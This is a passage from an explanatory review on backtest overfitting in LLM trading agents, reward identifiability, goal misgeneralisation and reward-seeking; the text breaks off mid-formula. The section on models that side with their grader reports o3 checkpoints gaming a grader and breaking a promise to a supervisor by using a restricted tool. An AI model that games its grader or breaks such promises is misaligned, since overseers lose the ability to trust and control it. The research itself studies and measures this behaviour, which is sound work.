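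If performance in one half doesn't predict performance in the other, the winner's rank in the other half is random and the PBO is about 0.5. A lower value suggests that the ranking persists, and a higher value suggests that winners tend to do worse than average in the other half. Because the test uses only ranks, the PBO can be low even when every strategy is bad. If 99 strategies lose a lot of money and one loses a little, that one will rank first in both halves nearly every time.

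### Language models that search for strategies

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) applies both tests to language models that design trading strategies. Instead of writing code, the model builds each strategy by calling tools that select price and volume features, combine them and turn the result into holdings. The system records every strategy it evaluates, so no one has to remember how many were tried.

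The first set of experiments used 453 large US stocks, with the 200 most heavily traded eligible at any time. The model searched for strategies using prices from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay tested its best strategy on 2022 to 2025, after deducting commissions, spreads, borrowing costs and an estimate of how orders move prices. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, 99 of them valid. The best of these bet against recent price swings, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio in the search period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. With 102 trials on record, the threshold was 1.21, so the DSR was 0.86. On the later data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7% in four years, while the equal-weight portfolio gained 40.8%.

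The PBO for this search was only 0.01. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even as its profits disappeared. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better in the same experiment. Its best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33, and the strategy lost 29%.

Gencay certifies a strategy if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio on the later data excludes zero. None of the strategies discovered by a language model passed, but the test is demanding with four years of data. The interval extends about 1 in each direction, so even the equal-weight portfolio, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, could not have passed. In five shorter repetitions with GPT-4.1, every winning strategy made money on the later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Their DSRs were between 0.15 and 0.29, so the evidence for them is weak, but the experiment does not show that they were worthless.

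The second set used 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. Its search period ran from 2007 to 2016, and its test period from 2017 to 2025.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2007–2016 | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2025 | 95% interval, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 |
| Holding all 39 funds equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 |
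| Following each fund's own trend | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 |
| Random weights | −0.57 | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 |
| Language model's best discovery | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 |

The two passive portfolios passed the test, which shows that it can accept a strategy when the evidence is strong enough. The PBO of 0.80, calculated from the search period alone, correctly indicated that the model's discovery was likely overfit. The random portfolio nearly passed. It gained 23% in nine years, so a profit on unseen data is not by itself evidence of skill.

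The models could only use features based on price and volume, so the experiments do not cover agents that read news. The active strategies failed even though the list of stocks contains mostly companies that still existed at the end, which makes such strategies look better than they should.

### A strategy that knew tomorrow's prices

In another experiment, Gencay gave a strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later period. Its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 1.00, and it passed the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) test.

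This strategy would pass all these tests, because they measure whether luck could explain a result, and luck could not explain this one. Its ratio of 35 is far above the threshold of about 1.2. The strategy had the next day's returns in every block of the data, so it would outperform in both halves of any split. It had them in the held-out years too, because the same software supplied those prices. Its profits would disappear only in live trading, where the next day's returns would be unavailable.

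Gencay therefore prevents leaks by restricting what a strategy can use. The language model's tools offer no features containing future data, and the system acts on a signal no earlier than the following day. Telling a model to avoid future data is a much weaker safeguard, because its strategy may still use that data if the software makes it available.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 is suspicious, but a backtest that uses a little future information can produce returns that look like skill. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it used each headline's publication time and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published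 after the market had closed, which the first backtest had traded on at that day's closing price.

Wang checks for such leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen date with random ones and replaying the agent's recorded decisions. Everything the agent received up to that date must stay the same. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen dates were days when the agent made a decision. With dates at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

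### What a language model remembers

A language model's training data can leak future information into a backtest. If that data shows that Nvidia's shares rose sharply in 2023, a simulation of early 2023 does not test the model's ability to forecast, even if every document in the simulation is dated correctly.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' results from April to September 2021 with those from July to December 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period.

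Memorisation is one explanation for the fall. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a decline after the training cutoff is not enough to show memorisation, because the market has also changed. Two periods with equal market returns can still differ in volatility and in which stocks did well. A third possible explanation is selection, since developers may have tuned the agents on earlier years. Xu and colleagues note that the developers of FinMem, one of the five agents, chose its risk setting by its return in the test period.

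Two other experiments by Li and colleagues do not rely on comparing periods. In one, they removed important events or replaced prices with averages or random walks, and the agents still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. This suggests that the agents were relying on memory but does not prove it, because an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also score high. In the other, they asked three language models 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% to 93% across question types. This is direct evidence that the models can recall the outcomes, but it does not show how much that recall adds to an agent's profits.

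Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna's memory of stock prices by having it estimate, without market data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows before and after its training cutoff. For windows in 2022, before the cutoff, the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For windows after the cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

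Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave agents prices of Chinese stocks with the names and dates disguised. Ten language models tried to identify the stocks, and their first guesses were right at most 3% of the time. When one agent could see the real names, it justified its purchases with remarks about famous brands, although its data contained only prices. Disguising the names made it reason from the numbers but barely changed its median return, from −2.1% to −1.8%, so in that experiment recognising the companies affected its reasoning more than its results.

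### Profits from a rising market

An agent can also make money without skill, luck or leaked information, by holding shares while the market rises. To allow for this, researchers compare its returns with those of the market and of common styles of investing, such as buying recent winners. Suppose a portfolio tends to move 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves. If the market returns 10% above the risk-free rate, the portfolio should return 12% above it. If the portfolio returns 13% above it instead, the extra percentage point is its alpha, the part of the return that its exposure to the market does not explain.

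Wang ran six language models through three periods of the US market: the rise of 2026, the decline of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. A year is too short to detect a modest alpha, so Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 would mean no skill. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so stronger models might do better.

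Luck had a large effect on the rankings. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points. The choice of stocks also mattered. Because Wang chose 56 companies that are large today, holding them in equal amounts would have returned 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for an S&P 500 fund.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with ten models on Chinese stocks between January 2024 and April 2026. Market and style exposure largely explained the returns. Stock selection added almost nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

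Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, spots this problem by checking whether a trading condition and its opposite both work. If they do, the condition contains no information, and the profit comes from owning the funds while they go up. In a search over 232 daily trading rules, four passed every test on the first stretch of data, some buying after a 20-day fall in prices and others after a 20-day rise. Zhang tested three of the four on the next stretch, and all three failed.

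### Markets that change

A strategy can have a real advantage and then lose it. Investors use the term "market regime" for a period in which prices behave in broadly the same way, such as a calm rise or a volatile decline. A regime may end because of a political or economic shock, or because other investors copy a profitable pattern until it stops working. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, cite McLean and Pontiff's 2016 finding that returns from a market pattern shrink substantially after academics publish it.

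The timing of a decline is some evidence of its cause. If the backtested profit was luck, it disappears as soon as the strategy is run on new data, whichever period comes next. Profit from a leak in the software continues on every historical period and stops in live trading, while profit from a language model's memory stops at the model's training cutoff. If the market has changed, similar strategies that nobody selected for their results should decline at about the same time. A fund can check this if it keeps the returns of the strategies it rejected.

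In practice the causes are hard to separate. In one of Zhang's studies, a language model proposed a rule for selling options on a Nasdaq-100 fund that expire the same day. The seller collects a payment and owes money if the fund falls below a set level. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the data used to find it, 3.34 on a second period and 0.26 on a third, which the system allows to be opened only once. The rule came from the thirteenth run of the search, so luck could explain the fall, but the market may also have changed. The last two periods covered only six months each, so each annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. The difference between 3.34 and 0.26 is about one and a half times its own standard error.

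Another of Zhang's studies shows the dependence on market regime more clearly. A similar strategy on an S&P 500 fund made money on 95% of days before costs. Its worst weeks fell in three periods of market turmoil: April 2024, August to September 2024, and March to April 2025. Most of the losses came on the first day of a shock, after a calm day with no warning signs. Skipping the day after a large price move made the results worse, because option buyers were paying more by then. Backtest results for such a strategy depend heavily on how many shocks the test period contains.

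Gencay's own trading system for gold gained 34% between 2007 and 2016, then lost 13% between 2017 and 2025, while gold returned 257%. The system was often out of the market or betting against gold during that rise. It counted as a single trial in the experiment, but Gencay had developed it beforehand, and the count excludes any versions tried earlier.

### The Quantopian strategies

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) was the largest early comparison of backtests with later results. It covered 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a now-closed website where amateurs and professionals wrote and tested them. Each algorithm had at least six months of results on later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

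The relationship is weak partly because the follow-up was short. Even if the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests had measured them perfectly, six months of later results would be so noisy that the backtests would explain only about 11% of the variation in them. There is better evidence of overfitting in the finding that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Selection would produce that pattern, which noise in the later results would not explain.

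### Agents that did well on later data

Few studies of trading agents give enough information to judge a reported success. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs, and 9% of the papers adjusted a result for the number of trials. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of these had no control for what the model might remember.

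Some 2026 results do come from data that the model cannot have seen. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated brokerage account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. However, the account had a lower Sharpe ratio than the fund, and its largest fall was 26.8%, against 6.3% for the fund. The account ran on fixed rules throughout, without the language model. Its main rule was to buy recent winners, one of the styles that Wang's method would separate from skill.

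In *TradingMoE*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to trade and reported a Sharpe ratio of 5.09 on US stocks. The test used prices from 2023, but the underlying model came out in 2026, so prices memorised in training may have improved the result. A version built on a model from September 2024 avoids this problem because it was tested on cryptocurrency prices from 2025. It gained 68% that year, while bitcoin lost 6%. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.26, which for one year of data gives a DSR of about 0.90 even if it was the only version they tried. They also ran the system on live stock prices from April to June 2026, and it beat the alternatives they compared it with. Over three months, a single strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 to reach a DSR of 0.95.

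*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large groups of agents that traded at live prices in 2026. The first group, of 3,505 agents, traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March. The second traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. According to Zhang's summary of the results, neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices.

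The strongest positive result comes from Chen and Pu. Starting in April 2025, a language model searched the web every day and scored about 1,000 large US stocks before the market opened. Buying the 20 highest-scoring stocks each day returned about 50% over nine months, compared with 26% for the market, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. Memory and leaked prices cannot explain this, because Chen and Pu collected the scores before the outcomes existed. A rising market does not explain it either, because an alpha of 0.184% a day remained after they adjusted for the market and five other common sources of return. They estimate that trading costs would reduce this alpha by less than a tenth.

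Selection is harder to rule out. The alpha is 2.46 standard errors above zero, which would be convincing for a single portfolio chosen in advance. But Chen and Pu also looked at larger portfolios, at the lowest-ranked stocks, and at weekly, monthly and quarterly signals, and the advantage appeared only among the top-ranked stocks. The top-20 portfolio's deflated score would be just under 0.95 if it was the best of three independent alternatives, and about 0.81 if it was the best of ten. The alternatives overlap, so the number of independent trials is probably small. Chen and Pu are still adding new months to their record, and for those months the top-20 rule counts as a single trial because they fixed it before the prices existed.

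## Rewards and goals learned in one environment and applied in another

A trading rule tuned to a calm market may fail in a volatile one, even though the investor still wants the same thing. When the environment changes, a natural response is to keep the reward and train a new policy on it. This works if the reward is correct, but a reward inferred from data can fit those data perfectly and still be wrong once the dynamics change.

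### Braking on dry and wet roads

Suppose a car approaching a junction can brake early or late. Braking early always earns −0.5, because it costs time. Braking late earns +1 if the car stops at the line and −9 if it slides past. On dry roads it slides one time in ten, so the average reward for braking late is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0

and braking late is the better choice.

The developer doesn't know these rewards and infers them from recordings of good drivers on dry roads, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A learned reward of 0 for stopping and 0 for sliding fits the recordings as well as the true reward, because it also makes late braking worth 0 on average. A policy trained on it will drive well on dry roads, so no test there can expose the mistake.

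On wet roads the car slides half the time. The true value of braking late is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4, so the car should brake early. Under the learned reward, braking late is still worth 0, so a policy trained on it keeps braking late and loses 3.5 points of true reward at every junction. Training in an exact simulator of wet roads would not help, because the learned reward does not penalise sliding.

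Some rewards that fit the dry-road recordings are even worse. If stopping earns −1 and sliding earns +9, braking late is again worth 0 on dry roads, but it is worth +4 on wet roads. In general, a learned reward of y for stopping and x for sliding fits the recordings exactly when 0.9y + 0.1x = 0. For any number L, the rewards x = 9L/4 and y = −L/4 meet this condition and make braking late worth L on wet roads.

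### The theorem and the data it applies to

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result for rewards that can depend on the situation, the action and the next situation. They use the term S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next situation, for a change to the rewards for particular outcomes that keeps the average reward of every action in every situation the same under the training dynamics.

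The theorem holds for any true reward, training dynamics and deployment dynamics. Given any choice of numbers, one for each situation and action where the two sets of dynamics differ, some redistributed version of the true reward has exactly those numbers as its averages in deployment. The proof solves the same two equations as in the braking example, one for each set of dynamics. They always have a solution when the outcome probabilities differ.

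The theorem matters only if a reward and its redistributed versions would produce the same training data. That holds for any data that could be computed from a Q-function, which lists the average total reward that follows each action in each situation. Demonstrations are this type of data, whether the experts always choose the best action or only choose better actions more often, so even an unlimited number of them would not remove the ambiguity. For example, if drivers brake late 62% of the time on dry roads, one common model of imperfect choice implies that late braking is 0.5 points better than early braking. But the percentage does not determine how to divide the value of late braking between stops and slides.

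If annotators compare a recording that ends in a stop with one that ends in a slide, their choice depends directly on the rewards for those outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur in training, if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem about deployment therefore does not apply to an ideal reward model trained on such comparisons.

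The exact values are hard to recover from a limited number of comparisons. Stopping is 10 points better than sliding, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that an annotator will prefer the slide about once in 22,000 comparisons. If sliding earned −6 instead of −9, the annotator would prefer it about once in 1,100. A thousand comparisons of these two outcomes would often be too few to distinguish the two cases.

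Annotators who never make mistakes provide even less information, because their choices show only the order of the outcomes. Rewards of +1 for stopping, −0.5 for braking early and −1.5 for sliding have the right order, but they make late braking worth −0.25 on wet roads, so the car would still brake late. Annotators who judge the decision to brake late without seeing what follows can only report how well it tends to turn out on the roads they have in mind, so their judgments are ambiguous in the same way as demonstrations.

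The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the chance of sliding rose only from 10% to 11%, the true value of late braking would fall from 0 to −0.1. A redistributed reward could still give late braking a value of −4, but only by assigning −360 to a slide and +40 to a stop. If the developer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the learned value must lie between about −0.11 and 0.11, and the car makes the right choice. With this bound, a small change in the dynamics is much less dangerous than the change from dry to wet.

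The result also depends on how the developer describes the problem. Redistribution is impossible if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action. But a developer who describes the braking problem that way has to treat "stopped" and "slid" as separate situations with their own rewards, and the dry-road demonstrations still don't determine those rewards. The example also assumes that the reward model receives the same input at a wet junction as at a dry one. If its sensors detect the water, wet junctions are situations the recordings never covered, and their learned rewards depend on how the learning algorithm generalises.

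### Learning a reward from several environments

Recordings of drivers on wet roads would supply a second equation. Suppose that the drivers' choices show that late braking is worth 0 on dry roads and −4 on wet ones, with early braking fixed at −0.5. Then

0.9y + 0.1x = 0

0.5y + 0.5x = −4

and the only solution is y = 1 and x = −9, the true reward. It also gives the right answer on a damp road where the car slides 30% of the time, where late braking is worth −2. If late braking had a third possible outcome, such as a spin, the developer would need a third road with a suitably different set of probabilities.

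Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this approach succeeds. They assume that several experts share one reward but act in environments with different dynamics, or give different weight to later rewards. They also assume that the developer knows the dynamics, that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and that each expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. How often an expert chooses an action therefore shows how good it is.

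One expert is not enough. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, let λ be the weight of the bonus for variety, and let γ be the weight of later rewards. For any set of guesses v(s) about how valuable the situations are, the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next situation)

explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. With n situations, n numbers are therefore left undetermined. A second expert gives another formula for the same reward, with its own n unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal gives a system of linear equations in 2n unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the matrix of this system has rank 2n − 1. The constant always remains unknown, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no one's choices.

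Experts in the same environment can also be enough to recover the reward if they differ in how much they value the future. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward both from experts with different discount factors (γ) and from experts whose moves went in unintended directions at different rates.

The condition fails whenever some part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including the experts' actions, as the weather does for drivers and share prices do for small investors. No number of experts can then determine the whole reward. A learned driving reward might include a bonus for rain. Because driving cannot affect the weather, no recording could rule the bonus out, and it would not change how the car drives. A bonus for rising share prices would be equally harmless for a small investor, but a policy trained on that reward by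 a large fund could earn the bonus by pushing prices up with its own orders.

A developer doesn't need the whole reward to train a good policy in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the known experts gives the best policy there if and only if adding an expert from the new environment would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent off course. With four experts from environments with different winds, a learned reward still differed from the true reward but produced the best policy under other winds too. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Two environments were still enough for transfer to a third, even though the random shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 in the first two and 0.6 in the third.

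A developer who already knows something about the reward needs less data. In the investment model, the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including the firm's output and its investment. Using that fact made the reward fully identifiable despite the productivity shocks.

These guarantees are strong, but they depend on experts whose choices reveal exact values. Drivers who always choose the best action would show only that late braking is better on dry roads and early braking is better on wet ones. Rewards of +1 for stopping and −3 for sliding fit both observations. With these rewards, late braking on the damp road is worth −0.2, which is better than −0.5 for early braking. The car would therefore brake late and earn an average of −2 under the true rewards, instead of −0.5. Recordings from roads with slide rates close to 15%, where the better choice changes, would narrow the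 range of possible rewards. Real drivers follow neither model exactly, and Rolland and colleagues tested their results only in small simulated environments.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even if the reward function is correct everywhere, the policy may not learn to pursue what the function rewards. For example, a driving simulator might always place another car in front at a red light. A policy that stops at red lights and a policy that stops when the car in front stops would then take the same actions and earn the same reward, so training would not favour either. On an empty street, the second policy would drive through the red light. The reward function would penalise this, but the policy is no longer being trained.

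Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they placed the coin at random in new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

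The reward was correct, since agents received it whenever they reached the coin and at no other time. In training, running right was as good a way to get the reward as seeking the coin, and it may have been easier to learn. The coin still had some effect on the agents' behaviour, as they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that ran straight to the end could miss the coin and lose the reward, so the two goals no longer always earned the same reward.

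A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In one maze experiment, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese in later mazes, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents did better as the region grew, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because the corner remained a good guide as long as the cheese was nearby, whereas in a related experiment a randomly placed coin could be anywhere in the level.

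It can also be hard to tell what goal a policy has learned. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept running right. The same training run also produced a critic, a network that estimated future reward during training (unrelated to Waymo's model of that name). The critic gave its highest values when the agent was next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference, although the reward was for the coin.

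### The wrong goal or a loss of ability

A policy can also fail in a new environment by no longer doing anything useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It earned points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

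When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost the ability to navigate properly and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent moved through the obstacles as well as before but followed the new partner and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to notice the mistake and try another order.

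The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. In this game, an agent that gets stuck or wanders about typically scores around zero, but the agent that followed the wrong partner lost many points because it still had the skill to reach the wrong spheres. Similarly, a self-driving car that cannot interpret an unfamiliar junction may stop and block traffic, while one that has learned to follow the car in front may drive smoothly through a red light.

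Langosco and colleagues define the difference by whether a policy's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They tested this on simulated paths through a grid. When a policy went to the place where its goal used to be, the method gave a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. When a policy had only memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

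Shah and colleagues use a test that is easier to apply to large neural networks. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt makes it perform well. If a few examples of empty streets taught the car to stop at red lights, it already had the necessary abilities and had learned the wrong goal. By this standard, many trading policies fail because they lose ability. After the market changes, a policy may have no skill that would earn money, however its developers retrain it.

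Goal misgeneralisation, unlike the omissions in driving rewards discussed earlier, lowers the agent's score on the reward it was trained on. If an agent runs past the coin, a developer who keeps measuring that reward after deployment can see that something is wrong.

Language models can fail in the same way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first, which the examples had not ruled out.

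### Models that side with their grader

A language model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what they intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the pursuit of grader approval "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. By their definition, a reward-seeking model must have some internal representation of its grader and adjust its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The CoinRun agents and most driving policies probably have no such representation, so they may learn the wrong goal without being reward-seekers.

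Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. A copy from late in the run reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

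Such examples are suggestive, but a model may recognise them as tests. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore supplied the information about preferences through training instead of the prompt. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

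Suppose the first copy uses the grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs, and the second copy, whose documents attribute that style to users, uses it in 30%. The 50-percentage-point difference measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over users'. The swap is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

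Across 14 coding tests, checkpoints from later in o3's training run more often chose the grader's preferred style over the style preferred by users or OpenAI's leadership. The styles were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks. This trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The checkpoints' preferences between other parties changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with more serious consequences. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

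| Copy of the model | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. When the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, the late copy broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents. When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the rate fell to 9%. The late copy could therefore keep its promise, and whether it did depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. A summary by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

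This is good evidence that siding with the grader increased during that run, because each percentage comes from about 300 attempts and a 78-point difference is far too large to be chance. The evidence is weaker for language models in general. The copies came from a single run and had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 run may have been unusual.

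### When more varied training helps

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels made running right a worse strategy than looking for the coin. Shah and colleagues recommend training in more varied environments to correct other wrong goals in the same way, but point out that developers would have to anticipate every relevant difference. Many features of the world stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. For example, an assistant that learned before 2020 to book restaurant tables whenever friends wanted to meet would have had no training examples from a pandemic.

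A level with the coin in an unusual place penalises agents that run to the right, but no level can penalise a reward-seeking agent for correctly working out what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding environments does not remove reward-seeking if it earns as much reward in the new ones as the intended behaviour does.

More variety in training could even encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* argues this with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers would be able to use such measurements to test arguments that they have so far made mostly in words.

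Suppose a policy can solve each task either with a habit that works only in the task's environment or with a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each habit starts with a weight of 1, and the general strategy starts with a weight of one in a million. The general strategy works in every environment, so every training update strengthens it, and its weight grows by a factor of e²⁰ (about 485 million). Only updates in a habit's own environment strengthen it, so if there are k equally common environments, its weight grows by a factor of e^(20/k).

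| Environments | Growth of each habit | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 million times | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 22,000 times | 2% |
| 4 | 148 times | 77% |
| 10 | 7.4 times | 98.5% |

The calculation assumes that each update strengthens a strategy by the same amount even if the policy hardly ever uses it. In real training, a strategy that the policy never tries earns no reward and is not strengthened. The table also leaves out an important competing strategy, doing what the user wants, which is also general and would gain just as much from variety.

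Variety alone therefore favours general strategies over narrow habits, but it doesn't favour following the grader over serving the user. Following the grader earns more reward only where the grader makes mistakes, for instance by accepting a program that passes its tests but doesn't do what the user asked. Adding environments whose graders make such mistakes gives reward-seeking an extra advantage. If the new graders are accurate, the two strategies earn the same reward, and which one the model learns depends on where it started and which is easier to learn.

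Some evidence suggests that good traits learned in one setting can carry over to others. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) followed up a study in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, in a similar way. The traits also improved in subject areas that the training had not covered, and the model did better on broader alignment tests. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried.

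These gains show that the training carried over to new situations, but they don't show which goal the model learned. A model that had become better at recognising what graders reward could also improve on alignment tests. Training copies of GPT-OSS-20B on Højmark and colleagues' two sets of documents, before and after the trait training, would help separate these explanations. If the model had learned to value truthfulness itself, it should remain truthful even after reading that its grader rewards something else.

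## Roads and markets that react to the policy

A policy can face changes it did not cause, such as wet roads or a moved coin, but its own actions also change its environment. Recordings of other people's actions contain little information about the effects of the policy's actions. For example, a recording of a car waiting at a junction while a van passes does not show whether the van would have braked if the car had pulled out.

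Collecting more recordings helps only partly. Drivers who pull out in front of a van have usually seen that it is far away or slowing down, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a policy pulls out where they would have waited. Recorded prices have a similar limit, because they come from a market in which the policy placed no orders.

### How small driving errors grow

Many driving policies start by imitation, with a neural network learning to predict from camera images what a human driver did next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slight drift from the centre of the lane can build up until the car leaves the road. Human drivers seldom drift far, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. As the car drifts further, its situation resembles the training data less, and another error becomes more likely.

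In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a trip consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible). Suppose also that the policy departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. The policy's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

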